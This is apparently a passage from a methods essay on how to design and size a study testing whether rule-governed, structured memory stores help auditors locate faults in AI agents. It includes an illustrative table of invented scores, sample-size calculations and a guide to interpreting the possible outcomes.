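| Structured records | Fixed rules | Event log | Memory | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Summary that a model rewrites | 30 |
| No | No | Yes | The same summary, with the log | 62 |
| No | Yes | No | Free-text notes that rules replace and expire | 34 |
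| No | Yes | Yes | The same notes, with the log | 63 |
| Yes | No | No | Structured facts that a model updates | 40 |
| Yes | No | Yes | The same facts and model, with the log | 70 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Structured facts that rules update | 55 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The same facts and rules, with the log | 72 |

The log here holds the messages and tool results, every change to the memory with its recorded reason, and a list of what went into each prompt. Without the log, the auditor sees only the contents of the memory store.

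Comparing the two memories that have structured facts and a log best isolates the effect of the rules, because those memories differ only in whether rules or a model make the updates. In the invented scores, the rules add 2 points with a log (72 against 70) and 15 without one (55 against 40). Comparing the full rule-governed system with the bare summary would show a gain of 42 points, which readers might attribute entirely to the rules.

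The effect of rules averages 5.5 points over the four pairs, but this average describes none of them well. The experimenters should therefore report the effect for each pair and test whether the benefit of rules depends on having a log.

The two combinations of rules and free text are the least natural, because a rule can't replace an old note with a new one unless something marks both as about the same topic, and that mark is already a little structure. A team short of money could leave out these two combinations without losing the main contrast.

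Two more memories belong in the experiment because a good engineer might choose either of them over a rule-governed store:

- A strong log, with dates, speaker names, filters, keyword and meaning-based search, and a record of the passages that each search returned.
- A versioned summary that cites a message for each sentence and keeps a record of every rewrite.

The experimenters should give every memory system a display of similar quality and test the displays on a few auditors beforehand. Otherwise, the rule-governed store might do better only because, for example, the log lacked a search box.

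### How many judgements the experiment needs

In the user study for *AgentStepper* (2026), a debugger for software agents, three of the five people with the debugger found a bug in one agent, compared with one person in the control group. A study this small can detect a very large effect, but useful improvements are often smaller.

Suppose auditors locate 60% of faults with a model-updated store, and the experimenters want to detect a rise to 75% with a rule-governed one. They want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false positive in either direction. The number of independent judgements per arm is

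*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 from 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.60 and *p*₂ = 0.75, this gives 7.85 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150.

For the 150 judgements in each arm to be independent, each must come from a different person judging one faulty case. Giving each auditor several cases requires fewer people, but one auditor's answers are correlated because some auditors are better than others. If each person judges *m* cases and the correlation between one person's answers is *ρ*, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten faulty cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each arm needs about 285 judgements, which 29 auditors could supply. Judgements of sound cases are additional. Fewer people are needed if each auditor uses several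 memories on different cases, as in the study by Yan and colleagues.

The number of cases matters too. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Using the same cases in both arms removes most of this variation, but the benefit of rules may also differ between cases. If that benefit has a standard deviation of *τ* across *k* cases, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

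[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* + *τ*²/*k*

With *τ* = 0.15, ten cases would need about 690 judgements per arm, while 40 cases would need about 185, before allowing for correlated answers. Beyond a certain point, writing more histories helps more than recruiting more people.

Refuting the claim takes more data than supporting it, because a statistically non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. The experimenters first have to decide what gain would be too small to matter. If rules truly made no difference and both arms scored 60%, they would need about 380 independent judgements per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point gain, and about 1,500 per arm for a five-point gain. They should therefore put most of the auditors in four arms: the two structured stores with logs, the strong log and the cited summary.

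Model auditors can supply thousands of judgements cheaply, and companies will probably use them for real audits. But repeated runs of one model on the same case aren't independent, so Chen and colleagues treated them as one cluster. Some models' reported confidence is also a poor guide to whether their judgements are correct. The Qwen model in their test reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected sound work and 94.9 when it correctly accepted it. The experiment should analyse models and people separately and include both a weak and a strong model, because the two may do best with different records.

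### What each result would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| With structured facts and a full log in both arms, auditors locate clearly more faults when rules make the updates | The rules themselves help, as the claim requires |
| Rules help without a log but make almost no difference with one | Rules partly make up for missing records, and keeping the log would do the same job |
| Structured records help equally whether rules or a model update them | The benefit comes from the format, which a model-managed store can share |
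| Rules help with wrong supersession and expiry, but not with extraction, retrieval or unused evidence | Rules explain the update step, and the claim should say only that |
| Auditors are faster with rules but no more accurate | Rules make audits cheaper but no more reliable |
| Auditors report more faults with rules and also accuse more sound steps, with the same *d*′ | Rules make auditors more suspicious |
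| Accuracy stays the same, but confidence in wrong answers rises | Rules make auditing worse, because mistakes become harder to catch |
| Rules do no better than a model's updates, the full rule-governed store does no better than the strong log or the cited summary, and the data exclude a ten-point gain in each comparison | The claim is false for these systems and tasks |

The fourth result seems most likely, because none of LEDGER's 47 failures came from a misapplied rule. If rules help with only two of the five faults, their value also depends on how common those two are in practice, which is another reason to count natural faults.

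The results might also differ between human and model auditors. If rules helped only the models, a company that automates its audits would have good reason to adopt them, but users would gain little when checking their own profiles.

### What a smaller paper could report

Most teams that build a memory system can't pay for hundreds of auditors. A paper that calls its memory auditable should still report a few things that one or two people could measure in about a week:

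- **Support.** The share of at least 100 randomly chosen facts that the source messages justify, as judged by someone outside the team. If the share is 80%, the margin of error is about eight points.
- **Complete histories.** The share of randomly chosen changes for which the records give the source message, the date, the old and new values, the rule version and the reason.
- **Replay.** The number of past states that the team rebuilt from the records, and how many matched copies saved at the time.
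- **Rule activity.** How often each rule fired, how often a fallback bypassed the rules, and how many of a sample of retirements were wrong.
- **A swap test.** What changes when a model makes the updates from the same saved candidate facts, with the same log.
- **A small audit.** The results of a few outsiders investigating about ten incidents, some with no fault, using the new memory for half and a searchable log for the rest. The paper should give their times, false accusations and confidence when wrong.

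The small audit cannot establish a difference of 15 points, but it can reveal serious problems, such as a reason field that nobody understands or a source link that opens the wrong message. If the team publishes the incidents and the scoring instructions, others can add auditors until the sample is large enough.
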